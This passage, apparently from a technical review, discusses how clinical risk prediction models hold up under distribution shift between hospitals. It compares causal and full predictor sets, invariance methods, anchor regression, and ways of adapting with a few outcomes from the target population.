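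Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer a different explanation for why full models do well. They argue that populations often differ in an unrecorded common cause of the predictors and the outcome. For example, smoking may be unrecorded and more common in one population than in another. P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can then all change at once, and there may be no stable set of predictors.

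In their simulation, the outcome rises with a predictor within every population, but populations with higher predictor values have lower outcomes. A model trained on the pooled data learns that the outcome falls as the predictor rises, and so do models trained with IRM and REx. Giving the model summary statistics of each population, such as the predictor's mean and spread, restores the correct direction. Adding a variable related to the unrecorded cause improves the predictions further.

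The lung cancer example shows why a predictor that doesn't cause the disease can help. In the earlier case, nobody records smoking, and half the patients smoke in one hospital but only a fifth in another. A model without predictors from the first hospital overestimates the average risk in the second by 6 percentage points. If both hospitals also have a breath test for carbon monoxide, which is positive in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, a model from the first hospital that uses the breath test gives a risk of 28% after a positive result and 12% after a negative one. Its average prediction in the second hospital is 16%, so the average error falls from 6 percentage points to about 2. Both models are unstable by the d-separation test, even though the one with the breath test is much closer to the truth.

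Reddy and colleagues presented further results in *When Shifts Happen* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The table gives the accuracy of several methods in new populations, with predictors sorted the way Nastl and Hardt sorted them.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
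| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Restricting boosted trees to the causal set lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. Their accuracy also fell more between populations, by 11 points compared with 8 for the full model. The arguably causal set did about as well as the full set, and slightly better for three of the five methods. Most of the accuracy loss in this table therefore comes from leaving out plausible causes. IRM and REx, which are designed to find stable relations, were the least accurate methods with every set.

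### Using a few outcomes from the target

Developers do not always have to choose in advance between using only stable predictors and using all of them. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues ask how much it helps to have a list of predictor sets that may be stable when a developer has plenty of source data and a few outcomes from the target population.

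The table gives each model's mean squared error in the target for the earlier example, in which two of four predictors cause the outcome and the other two are its effects. The process that produces one of the effects does not shift. The other three predictors each shift by t standard deviations of the noise.

| Predictors used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
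| Both causes and the unshifted effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The full model is the best of these until t reaches about 1.2. A model with only the causes overtakes it only when t reaches about 2.4. The last row is the model that invariant causal prediction would choose if the training populations differed only in that one cause. Every subset containing that cause would pass the test, so it would be the only predictor they all shared, and the model would be the worst in the table.

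The researchers' procedure trains one model on source data for each candidate set and splits the target data in half. It uses the first half to fit a model on target data alone, then discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only model, so a bad list of candidates does little harm. Otherwise, it uses the second half to average the remaining candidates, giving more weight to the accurate ones. It then discards those far from the average and repeats until there are no more to discard.

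The number of target outcomes a developer needs is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in target error between good and bad candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably succeed with far fewer. In linear models, the gap between stable and unstable candidates grows with the square of the shift, so doubling a large shift cuts the required number to about a quarter.

Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large. When the shift is small, the full source model is close to the best, and the procedure chooses it. Medium shifts are harder, because with four outcomes from the target, the procedure could not eliminate the unstable models and did worse than the best stable model. The loss grew with the number of candidates, but most of it disappeared with eight outcomes. An analyst with few outcomes can reduce the loss by ruling out some shift nodes, which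 shortens the list of candidates.

The researchers then tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known from its physics. Three source environments had 10,000 measurements each, and the target was a fourth in which they had changed a setting they had not changed before. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error even with few target measurements. In a second test, on the activity of ten genes in human cells, invariant causal prediction accepted no subset, probably because many other genes were unrecorded, so the researchers had to consider all 512 subsets as candidates. Clinical records are probably more like the cells than the light tunnel, because many common causes go unrecorded.

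### Evidence from many hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured how much model performance varies between hospitals in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. Using 70,126 stays in 179 US hospitals, they trained models to predict death in intensive care in some hospitals and tested them in others. In the test hospitals, the median AUC was 0.80 and the median calibration slope was 0.85, with the middle half of the slopes between 0.73 and 0.98. Differences between hospitals were thus often large enough to distort the predicted risks, although overfitting could also explain part of the distortion. The study did not compare stable predictors with the full set of predictors, so it is evidence only about whether real shifts are large enough to matter.

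Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using nine databases from the United States, Europe and China that together cover 400,000 intensive-care patients. The tasks included predicting circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They kept three databases out of training because these differed most from the rest: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections.

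The researchers expected treatments to be a source of instability. Vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, have much the same effect everywhere, but doctors give them to very ill patients, so their association with death depends on local practice. Anchor regression limits a model's reliance on such associations without requiring a graph. It minimises

Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) · Σ_e n_e · (average error in database e)²

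where n_e is the number of observations in database e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model more for predicting too high in one database and too low in another. In theory, it protects against shifts of the kind seen between the training databases, but larger. The researchers also built a version that uses decision trees, for which no such guarantee exists.

The penalty improved predictions in new databases, most of all in those least like the training data, but the gains were small. Errors were about 1% lower in several databases and about 3% lower in the children's hospital. Londschien and colleagues note that earlier studies of intensive-care data had found little benefit from many other methods designed to handle shifts. Their own result agrees with the theory that stability matters more as the shift grows, but it also suggests that ordinary adult intensive-care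 units differ too little for this kind of protection to reduce average error much.

Londschien and colleagues also varied how much data the developers had from the target hospital. With very little, the model trained on outside data worked best unchanged. With more, refitting that model to the hospital's patients worked best, and with a great deal, the outside data added nothing. Earlier work on the same databases found that quadrupling the outside data improved performance about as much as doubling the local data. A hospital with many patients of its own may therefore gain more from refitting than from carefully choosing stable predictors.

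The clearest real example of a harmful shift is a change in record-keeping. Nastl and Hardt suggest prediction across such a change as a task where causal methods could prove useful. The Boston hospital in their study replaced its intensive-care record software in 2008, which changed how it stored many measurements. Other researchers had trained models on its patients from 2001 and 2002. Performance dropped sharply after the change if the models used the raw records, but much less if clinicians first grouped the entries for the same physical quantity. In a selection diagram, the shift node points to the recorded values and not to the patients' condition, and the grouping brings the recorded values closer to the true ones. The clinicians needed to know which entries measured the same thing, but they did not need a full graph of what causes death in intensive care.
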